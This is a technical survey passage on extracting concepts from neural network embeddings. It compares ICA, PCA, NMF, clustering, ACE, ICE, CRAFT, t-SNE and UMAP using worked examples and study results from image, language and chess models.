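Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, trace such conditions to the fact that different concepts can produce exactly the same embeddings. Suppose half the embeddings are of type u and half are of type v. One concept could always produce u and another always produce v. Alternatively, a concept present in three quarters of the inputs could produce u two thirds of the time and v otherwise, while a second concept, present in the remaining quarter, always produces v. Both explanations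 give equal numbers of u and v, but they differ in which concept is present when v appears.

Their main theorem tests whether the answer is unique by comparing two sets of transformations of the concepts. The first contains every transformation after which the concepts still satisfy the assumptions made about them, such as independence. The second contains every transformation that can be offset by changing the process that turns concepts into embeddings, within the assumptions made about that process. Under some technical conditions, the answer is unique if the two sets share only harmless transformations, such as reordering the concepts.

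ICA assumes that embeddings are a linear function of the concepts. This alone determines the concepts only up to an invertible linear transformation. Requiring them to be independent with a variance of 1 narrows the possible transformations to rotations and reflections. If the concepts are all Gaussian, they cannot be determined any further, because rotations and reflections leave their joint distribution unchanged. For example, two Gaussian concepts and their rescaled sum and difference would fit the embeddings equally well. If at most one concept is Gaussian, only the order and signs of the concepts remain undetermined. Linearity is also essential, since independence does not determine the concepts uniquely when embeddings can be an arbitrary function of them.

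The same theorem covers dictionary learning, the classical problem behind sparse autoencoders, in which there may be more concepts than activations but at most s concepts are present in any input. The answer is unique up to order and scale if every set of 2s concept directions is linearly independent. If two different combinations of s concepts gave the same embedding, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2s directions that adds up to zero, which linear independence rules out. Squires and Ravikumar note that standard sparse autoencoders do not impose this condition, though an analyst can check for it afterwards.

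All these results assume unlimited data and a correct model of how concepts produce embeddings. If that model is wrong, a method may return the same components every time even though none of them matches a concept the network uses.

### When concepts occur together

Independence is a demanding condition because many concepts occur together. Leemann and colleagues describe an image classifier that mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern. Most pictures of jack-o'-lanterns have dark backgrounds, and the classifier had learned to use the darkness. Explaining this error requires separating darkness from pumpkins, which is hard when the two nearly always appear together. *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (2024) points out that the components ICA finds in real embeddings are only approximately independent, because the data does not fit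 ICA's model.

ICA can mix concepts that are correlated. In the two-concept example, suppose c₁ and c₂ are each still present half the time but now agree in 90% of inputs. The difference c₁ − c₂ is zero in those inputs and ±2 in the rest. Scaled to a variance of 1, it has an excess kurtosis of 7, much farther from zero than the −2 of either concept. ICA based on kurtosis will therefore find c₁ − c₂. Its components have to be uncorrelated, so the other one is c₁ + c₂. These are the same mixtures that PCA found when the concepts were independent.

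Leemann and colleagues propose two methods that don't depend on how often concepts occur together. Both use the network's gradients. For any direction, the gradients form a map of how much the image's score along that direction would change if each pixel changed slightly. Disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) looks for directions whose maps do not overlap. A bird's wing colour affects the wing pixels and its head colour affects the head pixels, so DMA can separate the two concepts even if wings and heads usually have the same colour.

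Independent mechanism analysis (IMA) allows the maps to overlap as long as they are at right angles, meaning that their pixel-by-pixel products add up to zero. This covers, for example, the colour and width of the same bar. IMA also requires the relative strengths of the maps to change from one image to another. Otherwise, it could not distinguish a division of the sky into left and right halves from one into upper and lower halves.

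Both methods also assume that the network encodes the factors linearly and ignores unrelated changes in the image. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that real images rarely meet these requirements exactly.

The first tests of the theory used artificial images and a score from 0 to 1 that is highest when each component predicts exactly one true factor and each factor has its own component. On images of four bars that affect separate pixels, which meet only DMA's assumptions, DMA scored 1.00 and IMA 0.24. On images of a single bar whose colour, width and position change, which meet only IMA's assumptions, IMA scored 1.00 and DMA 0.26.

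The next tests used Shapes3D, a collection of computer-generated scenes with six known factors, such as the colour of the floor and the size of an object. Leemann and colleagues made pairs of factors correlated and trained four kinds of autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. All four were designed to put each factor on its own axis. DMA scored best in 11 of the 12 combinations of autoencoder and correlated pair. PCA's components scored worse than the autoencoder's original axes in all 12, and ICA's scored better in only two.

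An ordinary classifier is a more typical test case, because its training does not encourage separate axes. The network sorted Shapes3D images into eight classes and had a six-dimensional embedding.

| Directions | No correlation | Moderate | Stronger | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original axes | 0.286 | 0.247 | 0.244 | 0.238 |
| PCA | 0.343 | 0.373 | 0.376 | 0.238 |
| ICA | 0.652 | 0.311 | 0.309 | 0.409 |
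| IMA | 0.266 | 0.333 | 0.302 | 0.295 |
| DMA | 0.369 | 0.392 | 0.411 | 0.435 |

ICA scored far higher than the other methods when the factors were independent, but lost about half its score when two of them became moderately correlated. DMA scored highest at every level of correlation, but its scores stayed below 0.45, and it beat PCA by only 0.02 at the moderate level. Extracting correlated concepts remains a largely unsolved problem, even in a small, artificial world with six factors.

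Leemann and colleagues also extracted 30 components from the 512-dimensional embeddings of a network trained on bird photographs. One DMA component ran from mostly black birds to white ones, and another varied with the colour of the bird's back. No true factors are available for photographs, so they compared the component scores with human-annotated attributes. DMA's components usually matched the attributes more closely than PCA's or ICA's did. They recommend ICA when there is evidence that the concepts are independent, and DMA for images when there isn't.

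### Components in image networks

*Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (2025) reports that ICA, applied directly to small patches of natural photographs instead of embeddings, finds filters similar to those in the first layer of an image network. Many of these are Gabor filters, which respond to edges or stripes of a particular width and angle.

*Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) reports an early test of dimension reduction on a case with a known answer. Dey and colleagues built a bank of 28 Gabor filters that differed in frequency (how fine the stripes are), angle and phase (which side of an edge is dark). They collected the filters' activations, applied several methods and generated images for points along each component to see what changed. ICA found all three dimensions. PCA found frequency and phase but missed angle,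 which Dey and colleagues suggest is because its components have to be at right angles to each other. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) found none of the three.

Dey and colleagues repeated the comparison on the first two layers of the image classifier InceptionV1, where an earlier manual study of the neurons suggested seven dimensions to look for. With 16 components, ICA found all seven in both layers, while PCA found five in one layer and six in the other. These results depend on people judging whether a series of images shows the expected change, which the researchers acknowledge risks confirmation bias. The early layers of a network also detect much simpler features than concepts such as "zebra".

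Dey and colleagues later changed direction in a revised version of the work, published in 2025 as *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*. It compares principal components with single neurons in the image classifier AlexNet. In one layer, 42 components explained 80% of the variance, while 2,782 neurons were needed to explain as much. PCA chooses components to explain as much variance as possible, so only the size of the gap is informative. Their other tests are better evidence. In most layers, removing the highest-variance components reduced the network's accuracy more than removing the highest-variance neurons.

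Dey and colleagues also showed 22 people pairs of image sequences, one ordered along a component or neuron and the other shuffled. In every layer, people picked out the ordered sequence more often on average for components than for neurons. This shows that something changes smoothly along a component, though people can recognise a smooth change without being able to name it. Dey and colleagues conclude that explanations of networks like AlexNet should not be based on neurons. The study leaves open whether ICA would have done better than PCA.

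Graziani, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) describe the most complete trial of the procedure on a large image network in *Concept Discovery and Dataset Exploration with Singular Value Decomposition*. They ran 1% of the training images from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, through the classifier Inception V3. They then averaged the embeddings in a late layer over image positions and applied SVD to the resulting table. Their formula has no centring step, so the leading direction may mostly describe the average embedding.

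Graziani and colleagues ranked the directions by their influence on the network's output rather than by variance, because a direction with high variance may have little influence. For each image, they multiplied the image's score on a direction by the rate at which the output for a class would change if the embedding moved along that direction. A direction therefore ranks low if the images hardly activate it or if moving along it hardly affects the output. They averaged the products over the images of the class, compared the result with other classes, and kept the top-ranked directions.

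To show what a direction responds to, they calculated its score at every position in an image and masked out all but those above the 80th percentile. The remaining patches showed a zebra's coat, a lionfish's fins, the glossy reflections on a bubble, and the tyres and lettering of a police van.

Thirty participants then took part in three experiments. In the first, they answered ten questions by picking the odd one out of five masked images, four from one direction and one from another. They were right 88% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. In the second, they named concepts from three masked images each, and every name was judged correct. In the third, they voted on names other people had given, and agreement was above 91% for every question.

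These are good results, but the test was fairly easy. It covered ten directions, each the most relevant one for its class, and the odd image out came from a direction for something else. Participants may have recognised the kind of object rather than the precise concept. In the longer study mentioned below, people agreed less on the dog breeds and disagreed about which animal they were looking at.

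Graziani and colleagues also tested whether the network's performance depended on the concepts. Covering the pixels above the 80th percentile for a class's top concept seriously reduced performance for about 400 of the 1,000 classes. Covering the pixels for the top five concepts seriously reduced it for 962. But each mask hides roughly a fifth of the image, so five masks can hide a large part of it, which would impair almost any classifier. The covered images also look unlike the training images.

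Graziani, O' Mahony and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, added a test that avoids these problems. They left the images unchanged and zeroed the layer weights that contributed most to the top five concepts. As a control, they zeroed random weights.

| Accuracy | Unchanged network | Concept weights removed | Random weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|
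| Training images | 0.920 | 0.785 | 0.890 |
| New images | 0.762 | 0.676 | 0.734 |

Removing the concept weights lowered accuracy on new images by 8.6 percentage points, while removing random weights lowered it by 2.8. The difference is evidence that the network uses these parts of the layer. It is less clear that the network uses the concepts as people named them, because setting a weight to zero affects everything the weight contributes to.

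The longer study also found that the direction for "police van" responded to both vehicle parts and the paws and chests of dogs. To separate mixed concepts like these, Graziani and colleagues clustered the highest-scoring images and replaced the direction with one vector per cluster. This separated the police lettering from the dog fur, and split another direction into babies, teddy bears and necklaces. The new vectors are no longer at right angles to each other. Most SVD directions did not need splitting, and they needed it less often than single neurons did.

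The same scores can also help find problematic images. Graziani and colleagues flagged training images with unusual scores, including a shovel next to a lawn mower and a close-up of ants on wood that looked like a cliff. The network's accuracy was 0.90 on the flagged images and 0.93 on the rest. Its accuracy was 0.92 on images flagged using random directions, so the scores were only slightly better than random directions at finding images the network misclassifies.

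### Components in language models

PCA can find meaningful categories in language. *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (Musil and Mareček, 2022) applies ICA to word embeddings and contrasts it with earlier work on PCA. In that earlier work, the first principal component typically separated verbs from nouns, and later ones separated adjectives from adverbs, modal verbs from other verbs, and names from other nouns. PCA thus tends to produce a hierarchy that starts with the broadest distinctions. ICA components have no such order and usually capture a feature at only one end, where high scores mean the feature is present and all other scores mean it is absent, so a single threshold suits them well.

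*Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2023) applied PCA and ICA separately to word embeddings in seven languages. ICA found nearly the same axes in every language, while the patterns from PCA were less clear. ICA works on whitened embeddings, which have equal variance in every direction, so it must have found these axes from other features, such as skew and heavy tails. Agreement between languages is stronger evidence for the axes than stability within one dataset, though it could also reflect similarities between the training texts.

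Musil and Mareček later applied the full procedure to the language model Llama 3. They had the model generate text until it had produced 250,000 different words, inserted each word into the prompt "The meaning of the word", and collected the last token's embedding at layer 8. PCA reduced the embeddings from 4,096 or 8,192 entries to 512 or 1,024, and ICA then found the same number of components. They divided each word's scores by the length of its score vector, then used a threshold to turn each score into a yes or no.

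They gave 30 words from one end of each component to another language model, GPT-4o, which proposed a name. The larger Llama model's 512 components included more than 20 for different languages, more than 15 for geographical categories such as rivers and islands, and more than 40 related to programming. At least ten grouped words by their first or last letters. Categories can also combine, and the words in both "Instruments" and "Italian" included "cantabile" and "paganini". Some names fit badly. One component called "Nonsense" shared "bassoon" and "veena" with the instruments, and Musil and Mareček caution that GPT-4o may miss what a group has in common.

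Liu and Han studied how to make ICA work on ordinary text, where massive activations and other unusually long embeddings interfere with it. They collected one million embeddings per layer from GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. FastICA normally stops only when every component has settled, and on GPT-2 this happened in only 2 of 12 layers. Scaling each embedding to the same length before whitening raised the number to 8. Accepting a layer when 95% of its components had settled, and marking the remaining components as unstable, raised it to 10. For layers that still failed, they halved the number of components and tried again. Earlier disappointing results with ICA may therefore have come as much from the software as from the method.

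Liu and Han then drew 50 components at random from each model. Expert annotators proposed a label for each component from its highest-scoring examples, then wrote new prompts to test the label. One GPT-2 component, labelled "gaming language", scored 21.5 on a sentence about fighting a dragon and saving an "ult" (a special attack), but 0.2 on a sentence with the same structure about leaving before dinner. Of the 150 components, 127 received a label with high confidence and 8 remained unclear. Random sampling makes this a fairer test than showing only the best examples, though the annotators could revise a label until it fitted.

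ICA also consistently did better than PCA when a probe could use only a few components to predict a concept. This fits the theory, since a concept that PCA spreads over several components is harder to recover from a few of them.

Because ICA looks for non-Gaussian scores, it favours some concepts over others. A yes-or-no concept present in a share p of the inputs has an excess kurtosis of 1/(p(1 − p)) − 6. This is 95 for a concept present in 1% of inputs and −2 for one present in half. At about 21% it is zero, so kurtosis can't distinguish such a concept from a Gaussian. Liu and Han used a different measure, based on the logarithm of the hyperbolic cosine, which is less sensitive to extreme values. Even so, the components with the highest kurtosis tended to respond to a single word or short phrase, while those that depended on a wider context had lower kurtosis. ICA probably finds rare, sharply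 defined categories more easily than broad ones such as the tone of a text.

### Differences between paired prompts

An analyst who already has a concept in mind can write pairs of prompts that differ only in that concept and apply PCA to the differences between their embeddings. For example, a pair might contain the same question, once with an instruction to answer honestly and once with an instruction to lie. Subtracting one embedding from the other removes most of what the prompts share, including their topic. If the concept is the main remaining difference, the first principal component of these differences should point in the concept's direction.

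Centring the differences before PCA can remove the concept. Suppose four pairs give the differences (2, 0.1), (2, −0.1), (2, 0.3) and (2, −0.3). The concept is the 2 that they all share. Subtracting the average removes it, so PCA returns (0, 1), which is only noise. The analyst can either skip the centring or reverse the sign of a randomly chosen half of the differences, which brings the average close to zero. PCA then returns approximately (1, 0). PCA can't determine which end of the component means "honest", so the analyst has to use the labels for that as well.

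The labels in each pair make this method closer to a probe than to concept discovery, so probes are the natural comparison. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways to detect hallucinations (false statements that a language model has made up) from the embeddings of Llama-3.1-8B. Of the three considered here, linear artificial tomography (LAT) uses PCA and the other two are ordinary linear probes, all using the best single layer.

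| Method | Question answering | Transfer to general responses | Longer passages (FAVA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAT | 77.3% | 80.1% | 54.5% |
| Linear regression | 92.0% | 78.6% | 62.6% |
| Logistic regression | 92.8% | 71.0% | 57.8% |

On question answering, the probes were about 15 points more accurate than LAT. A probe is trained to separate the labelled examples, while PCA finds the direction of largest variation among the differences, which may not be the one that best separates them. When Beaglehole and colleagues applied the directions learned from question answering to general responses, LAT did slightly better than the probes. The probes may have relied partly on details of the question-answering data, but a lead of 1.5 points over linear regression on one dataset is weak evidence for that.

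The quality of the pairs matters more than the choice between PCA and an average of the differences. If every honest prompt contains the word "honest" and every dishonest one contains "lie", the component may detect those words. It may also detect length if the honest answers are longer. Subtraction can't remove consistent differences between the two sides, so the analyst needs pairs with varied wording and a test on text that doesn't mention honesty.

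## Finding parts and groups with non-negative factorisation, clustering and maps

PCA and ICA both allow negative scores, so they may represent an embedding as one component minus part of another. This is like describing a horse as a zebra minus its stripes, and people rarely describe things that way. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) builds every embedding only by adding parts. Clustering is stricter and assigns each input to a single group. Two popular mapping methods, t-SNE and UMAP, only try to place similar inputs close together on a page, without looking for directions.

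### Adding parts without subtracting

Like the other extraction methods, NMF approximates the table of embeddings A by a product UV. Here each row of V is a part, and each row of U lists how much of every part one input contains. The best tables are those that minimise

‖A − UV‖², where no entry of U or V is negative.

The double bars mean the sum of the squared entries of A − UV. PCA minimises the same error after centring the data, but lets the entries of U and V have either sign.

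A sum of non-negative parts can't reproduce a negative activation, so NMF suits layers whose activation function replaces negative values with zero, as in many image networks. Analysts don't centre the data first, because centring would bring negative values back. Plain NMF is a poor fit for the residual stream of a language model, which contains both positive and negative values.

Suppose a layer with three neurons produces these embeddings:

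| Photograph | Embedding |
|---|---|
| Zebra crossing | (2, 0, 2) |
| Brown horse | (0, 2, 2) |
| Zebra | (2, 2, 4) |

Two parts are enough to reproduce the table exactly, and we can find them from the zeros. Non-negative numbers can't cancel when added, so the zebra crossing, whose second activation is zero, can't contain any part that activates the second neuron. The horse does activate that neuron, so at least one of the two parts must too. This leaves only one part for the crossing, and it must be a multiple of (1, 0, 1). The horse can't contain that part because its first activation is zero, so the other part must be a multiple of (0, 1, 1). The zebra is then 2 × (1, 0, 1) + 2 × (0, 1, 1) = (2, 2, 4).

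The crossing and the zebra contain 2 units of (1, 0, 1), and the horse contains none. A threshold of 1 on this part recovers "striped", and the same threshold on (0, 1, 1) recovers "animal".

SVD without centring also reproduces the table exactly, using the directions (1, 1, 2) and (1, −1, 0), up to scaling. The crossing is (1, 1, 2) + (1, −1, 0), and the horse is (1, 1, 2) − (1, −1, 0). The leading direction points towards a striped animal, and the other corrects this by adding stripes and removing the animal, or the reverse.

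To score a new input, *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) keeps V fixed and finds the non-negative amounts of the parts that best reproduce the new embedding. These amounts are not the dot products used for scores so far. For example, the horse contains none of the part (1, 0, 1), but the dot product of its embedding with that part is 2 because both parts activate the third neuron.

### Why the answer depends on the starting point

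The zeros in the example left only one solution, apart from the order and scale of the parts. Suppose instead that the embeddings are (3, 1, 4), (1, 3, 4) and (2, 2, 4). The parts (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) still reproduce them exactly, in amounts of (3, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). The parts (3, 1, 4) and (1, 3, 4) also reproduce them exactly, in amounts of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½), but the first two photographs then have no parts in common.

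*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes all the embeddings that a set of parts can produce by addition as a cone with its tip at the origin. In the example, the cone between (3, 1, 4) and (1, 3, 4) lies inside the wider one between (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Both cones contain all three embeddings, so the reconstruction error is zero for both and can't be used to choose between them.

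The usual algorithm for NMF starts with a guess, then alternates between finding the best U for the current V and the best V for the current U until the error stops falling. Each step is an easy problem with a single lowest error. Fel and colleagues point out that finding the best U and V together is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The alternation may therefore stop at a solution that no small change improves, even though a better one exists. In the example with two exact solutions, starting from either pair of parts gives an error of zero immediately, so the algorithm never finds the other pair.

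The widely used library scikit-learn can hide this problem because it starts from an approximate SVD, so repeated runs on the same table tend to agree even when other solutions fit equally well. A better test is to run NMF from several random starting points and keep the parts that recur.

### Clustering as factorisation with one part per input

K-means clustering also alternates between two steps. It assigns every embedding to the nearest of k centres, then moves each centre to the average of its assigned embeddings. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* shows that k-means minimises the same error as NMF, under the tighter restriction that each row of U contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros. The rows of V are the centres, so UV replaces every embedding with the centre of its group.

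With two clusters, two of the three photographs in the first table must share a cluster. Grouping the zebra with the crossing gives a centre of (2, 1, 3) and a total squared error of 4. Either other pairing gives the same error, because all three embeddings are equally far apart, so the starting centres determine which pair ends up together. A third cluster would reduce the error to zero, but the zebra would then be in a group of its own, and the clusters wouldn't show that it shares stripes with the crossing.

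K-means needs no threshold, because each input is either in a group or not. It works best when inputs fall into separate kinds, and badly when one input can combine several concepts.

### Extracting image concepts with ACE, ICE and CRAFT

One way around the limit of one group per input is to cut up the inputs. A photograph of a police van shows tyres, lettering and asphalt, but a small piece of it may show only one of them. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, built their method ACE on this idea:

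1. Take 50 images of one class and divide each into 15, 50 and 80 segments, so that the pieces range from textures to whole objects.
2. Enlarge each segment to the network's input size, fill the rest of the image with grey, and collect the embedding at a late layer.
3. Sort the embeddings into 25 clusters with k-means and keep the 40 segments nearest to each centre.
4. Discard clusters whose segments come from only one or a few images, and clusters with very few segments.
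5. Rank the remaining clusters by their TCAV scores, which measure how often moving towards a concept raises the network's output for the class.

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 ImageNet classes in the Inception-V3 classifier. Thirty people then tried to pick the odd one out of six images. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% of the time for hand-labelled concepts. People agreed less on what the segments in a concept had in common. On average, 56% of participants described a concept with the most common word for it or a synonym.

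ACE also showed that the network's most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. Of the 50 training images that Ghorbani and colleagues inspected, 48 contained a jersey. For 20 of the 100 classes, the arrangement of parts mattered little to the classification. When the researchers pasted segments of a class's four most important concepts at random onto a blank image, the network still identified these classes correctly more than 80% of the time.

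One weakness is that ACE can split what people consider a single concept. It returned wavy, calm and shiny sea as three concepts, and Ghorbani and colleagues could not tell whether the network really distinguishes them. Another weakness is that the grey filling makes the segments unlike the photographs the network was trained on, which may change their embeddings.

*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) presents ICE, a method that runs whole images, rather than segments, through the network. Each position in the last grid of embeddings gets its own row in the table, and NMF extracts parts from these rows. Multiplying U and V reconstructs the embeddings, so Zhang and colleagues could feed the reconstructions into the rest of the network and measure how much its predictions changed.

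In a comparison of NMF, PCA and k-means, PCA preserved the network's predictions best, NMF came close, and k-means did worst. With 30 or more components per class, the network lost 2 to 5% of its accuracy when it used the PCA or NMF reconstructions.

The ranking changed when people had to understand the components. In a study with 157 participants, each question highlighted a region of an image and showed example images for five components, all from the same class. Participants chose the component that matched the region, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

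| Network and images | NMF | k-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF did much better than PCA in all three settings, but its lead over k-means was statistically significant only for Inception-V3. PCA may have been at a disadvantage because participants saw only high-scoring images, while a principal component often contrasts two things and is hard to interpret without examples from both ends. Even so, the result suggests that people who name PCA components from their highest-scoring images alone may misname them. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, participants were also about 78% confident with both NMF and PCA, although they were right only half as often with PCA.

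CRAFT, the method of Fel and colleagues, again cuts up images, but into rectangular crops that are enlarged to fill the whole input. This avoids the grey filling, and many modern networks are trained on similar crops. CRAFT selects images that the network assigns to a given class, whether or not that class is correct, because the aim is to explain the network rather than the labels. It averages each crop's embedding over positions and applies NMF to the averages.

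If a part is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where it is strongest and applies NMF to their embeddings at an earlier layer to split it into finer parts. A classifier gradually merges the features of a class in successive layers, so an earlier layer may still keep them apart. In one test, 73 volunteers looked for the odd one out among five crops of the same class. Machine-learning experts were right 70% of the time with the original parts and 75% with the finer ones. Non-experts improved from 61% to 67%, and only their improvement was statistically significant.

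To find out which concepts most affect the network's output, CRAFT multiplies the amount of each part by a random number between 0 and 1, reconstructs the embedding and runs the rest of the network. After many repetitions, it calculates the share of the variation in the output that involves each part. Removing parts in order of this share lowered the network's output faster than removing them in order of their TCAV scores. In one example, a network classified an image of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. The two most influential concepts were dirt and what looked like ski trousers, which people often wear when they shovel snow.

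Fel and colleagues also tested whether such explanations help people predict what a network will do. Participants studied some images with the network's answers and an explanation, then predicted its answers for new images. Averaged over three sessions, their accuracy was:

| Task | No explanation | ACE | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 62% | 71% | 94% |
| Leaves | 75% | 79% | 86% |
| Red fox or kit fox | 60% | 47% | 52% |

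Unlike ACE, CRAFT provides heatmaps showing where each concept occurs. It still reached 85% on huskies and wolves without them, so its concepts account for most of the gain. But on the foxes, people did worse with either method than with no explanation. None of the methods in the study, including six kinds of ordinary heatmap, clearly helped with this task. Concepts that people can recognise may still leave out whatever separates two similar classes.

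### What each restriction costs

*A Holistic Approach* compared PCA, k-means and NMF using embeddings from the layer just before the output. The table gives the results for ResNet50, averaged over ten ImageNet classes. Instability measures how much the directions a method finds change when it runs on different subsets of the images.

| Method | Reconstruction error | Share of amounts that are zero | Instability |
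|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0% | 0.38 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 44% | 0.14 |
| k-means | 0.66 | 95% | 0.08 |

NMF is slightly less accurate than PCA, but each image contains only about half of the parts. This makes an image easier to describe than with PCA, which gives it a non-zero score on every component. NMF was also far more stable than PCA. A method can find similar parts each time even though others would fit as well, so this stability is consistent with the problem of multiple solutions.

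The comparison used images from one class at a time. This puts PCA at a disadvantage, because it centres the data and so tends to miss whatever all the images share, such as a dog's head. NMF does not centre the data and can return such a part. The part helps to describe what the network associates with dogs, but no threshold on it will divide the photographs into useful groups.

As with PCA, a part that helps reconstruct the embeddings may have little influence on the network's answer, so ACE, ICE and CRAFT all add a separate measure of importance. Grass, for example, may be a useful part for reconstruction but have little influence on the answer "St Bernard".

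### NMF on a chess network

Many networks work on material that is harder to name than a photograph of a tyre. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) applied NMF to AlphaZero, a network that learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. The network keeps a vector for each square, so shading a chessboard can show how much of a part is present at each square. McGrath and colleagues extracted 36 parts, which they call factors, from each block of layers, or 720 in all.

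They could explain some of the factors, but most of those in the later layers remain unexplained. In a separate test with probes, accuracy for most of the human chess concepts they tried rose quickly in the early layers, then levelled off or fell. Both results suggest that known concepts describe AlphaZero's early layers better than its later ones.

There are at least two possible reasons. The later layers may represent ideas that human players don't have, or NMF may be mixing several familiar ideas into one factor. We can't tell which is right from the factors alone, because both would produce boards that no one can interpret.

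There is some evidence that people can learn concepts from AlphaZero. Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts in its internal representations with a different method, which also uses sequences of moves from AlphaZero's search. They turned these concepts into chess puzzles and gave them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. All four solved more puzzles after studying examples with AlphaZero's solutions. The sample is very small, and the study doesn't show what the unexplained NMF factors represent, but it suggests that a component can be meaningful before anyone has named it.

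### What t-SNE and UMAP preserve

PCA, ICA and NMF describe an embedding with a list of scores, which is hard to interpret quickly. A map gives each input a position in two dimensions so that an analyst can look for groups by eye. t-SNE and UMAP are the two most common methods for making such maps.

For each embedding, t-SNE converts the distances to all the others into similarities. The similarity at distance d is proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²). The method chooses σ separately for each embedding so that all embeddings have roughly the same effective number of neighbours. It then moves points on the page to make the similarities between them match those between the embeddings as closely as possible. The penalty for placing neighbouring embeddings far apart is much larger than the penalty for placing distant ones close together.

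UMAP links each embedding to a fixed number of nearest neighbours and gives closer neighbours stronger links, again adjusting the scale for each embedding. It then arranges the map by pulling linked points together and pushing randomly chosen pairs apart. Both methods therefore mainly preserve which embeddings are near each other and lose much of the other information.

The map can misrepresent the sizes of groups. Suppose neighbours are 1 unit apart in one group and 10 units apart in another. With σ set to 1 for the first group and 10 for the second, the similarity between neighbours is exp(−½), or about 0.61, in both. The groups may then look equally compact on the map, although the second is ten times more spread out.

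Long distances on the map are no more reliable. With σ at 1, an embedding 20 units away has a similarity of about 10⁻⁸⁷ and one 40 units away has about 10⁻³⁴⁷. Both are practically zero, so the difference has almost no effect on where t-SNE places them. The map may also split a continuous cloud of embeddings into two separate groups if the cloud is thin in the middle, because few neighbours link the two sides.

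Some distortion is unavoidable on any flat map. Ten embeddings can all be equally far from each other in a space with nine or more dimensions, but at most three points on a page can. A flat map of those ten embeddings will therefore show some pairs as closer than others, although all the pairs are equally far apart in the original space.

*LayerFlow* (Sevastjanova, Gerling and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that shows these errors for word embeddings. It finds clusters both on the map and in the full space and displays them together. It also checks each word's neighbourhood. If a word belongs to a cluster of 50 in the full space and only 40 of them are among its 50 closest points on the map, 20% of the cluster is missing from that neighbourhood, and the words there instead are false neighbours.

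### Why a line on a map is not a threshold

A vertical line on a PCA plot is a threshold on the first component, which gives a simple rule that anyone can apply to a new input.

A line drawn on a t-SNE or UMAP map doesn't correspond to a simple rule in embedding space. The map's axes don't match directions in that space, and a point's position depends on all the other inputs in the sample. Adding inputs or starting from a different random arrangement can move the point to the other side of the line. In the full space, the line may correspond to a curved boundary or to several separate pieces. Flat maps of the Earth have a similar problem. Alaska and eastern Siberia are close together but usually appear at opposite edges, so a line down the middle of the map separates them.

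A group on a map is still a useful hint. To check it, an analyst can train a linear probe on the full embeddings to separate the group from the rest, then test the probe on inputs that were not on the map. If the probe succeeds, a threshold along one direction recovers the group. If it fails, the group may have a nonlinear boundary in the full space, or the map may have created it.

Carter and colleagues introduced activation atlases in 2019 to summarise a whole layer with a map. They arrange embeddings from a very large number of images on the map and divide it into a grid. For each cell, they average the full embeddings and generate a picture that produces a similar response in the network. The pictures change gradually across the grid, for example from one kind of animal to another. Although the averages are calculated in the full space, the map determines which embeddings go into each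 one. If a cell contains many embeddings that are close on the map but far apart in the full space, its picture can show something that no real input resembles.

Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022), in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, cluster the full embeddings instead of a map. They average each neuron's activations over the image, divide by the neuron's largest absolute value, and cluster the results with HDBSCAN. This method finds regions where embeddings are densely packed, doesn't require the number of clusters in advance, and can leave unusual inputs unclustered.

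In a late layer of one image network, this produced a cluster of people holding fish. Some fish clusters in the prediction layer also contained only fish in people's hands. Bäuerle and colleagues checked the training images for tench, a freshwater fish, and found that almost all of them showed someone holding one. The network may have learned to recognise the pose along with the fish.

Clustering in the full space avoids the distortions of a map, but the result still depends on the analyst's choices. In an early layer, clustering on averages and standard deviations put most images with an artificial white background into one cluster. Clustering on averages alone split them into three clusters, and clustering on maximum values mixed them with photographs that contained bright areas. More inputs also generally produced more and finer clusters, so the number of clusters is not a count of the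 concepts in a layer. Eight machine-learning practitioners mostly agreed on names for a selection of the clusters, but this was a small, informal check.

A map can also show neurons instead of inputs. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025), SemanticLens collects image crops that strongly activate a neuron, runs them through a second network that places images and text in a shared space, and averages the resulting vectors to represent the neuron. UMAP then maps all the neurons of a layer, with those for animals in one area and those for vehicles in another.

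Dreyer and colleagues use the map only as an overview. They search for a concept by comparing its vector with each neuron's vector in the full space, so distortions in the map don't affect the results. In the image classifier ResNet50v2, they found over a hundred neurons related to dogs, but none for the Angus and Hereford breeds of cattle. Neurons important for the class "ox" responded to palm trees, carts and Indian people. The researchers then generated pictures of an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, without an ox. The network ranked "ox" among its five most likely answers for more than half of these pictures.

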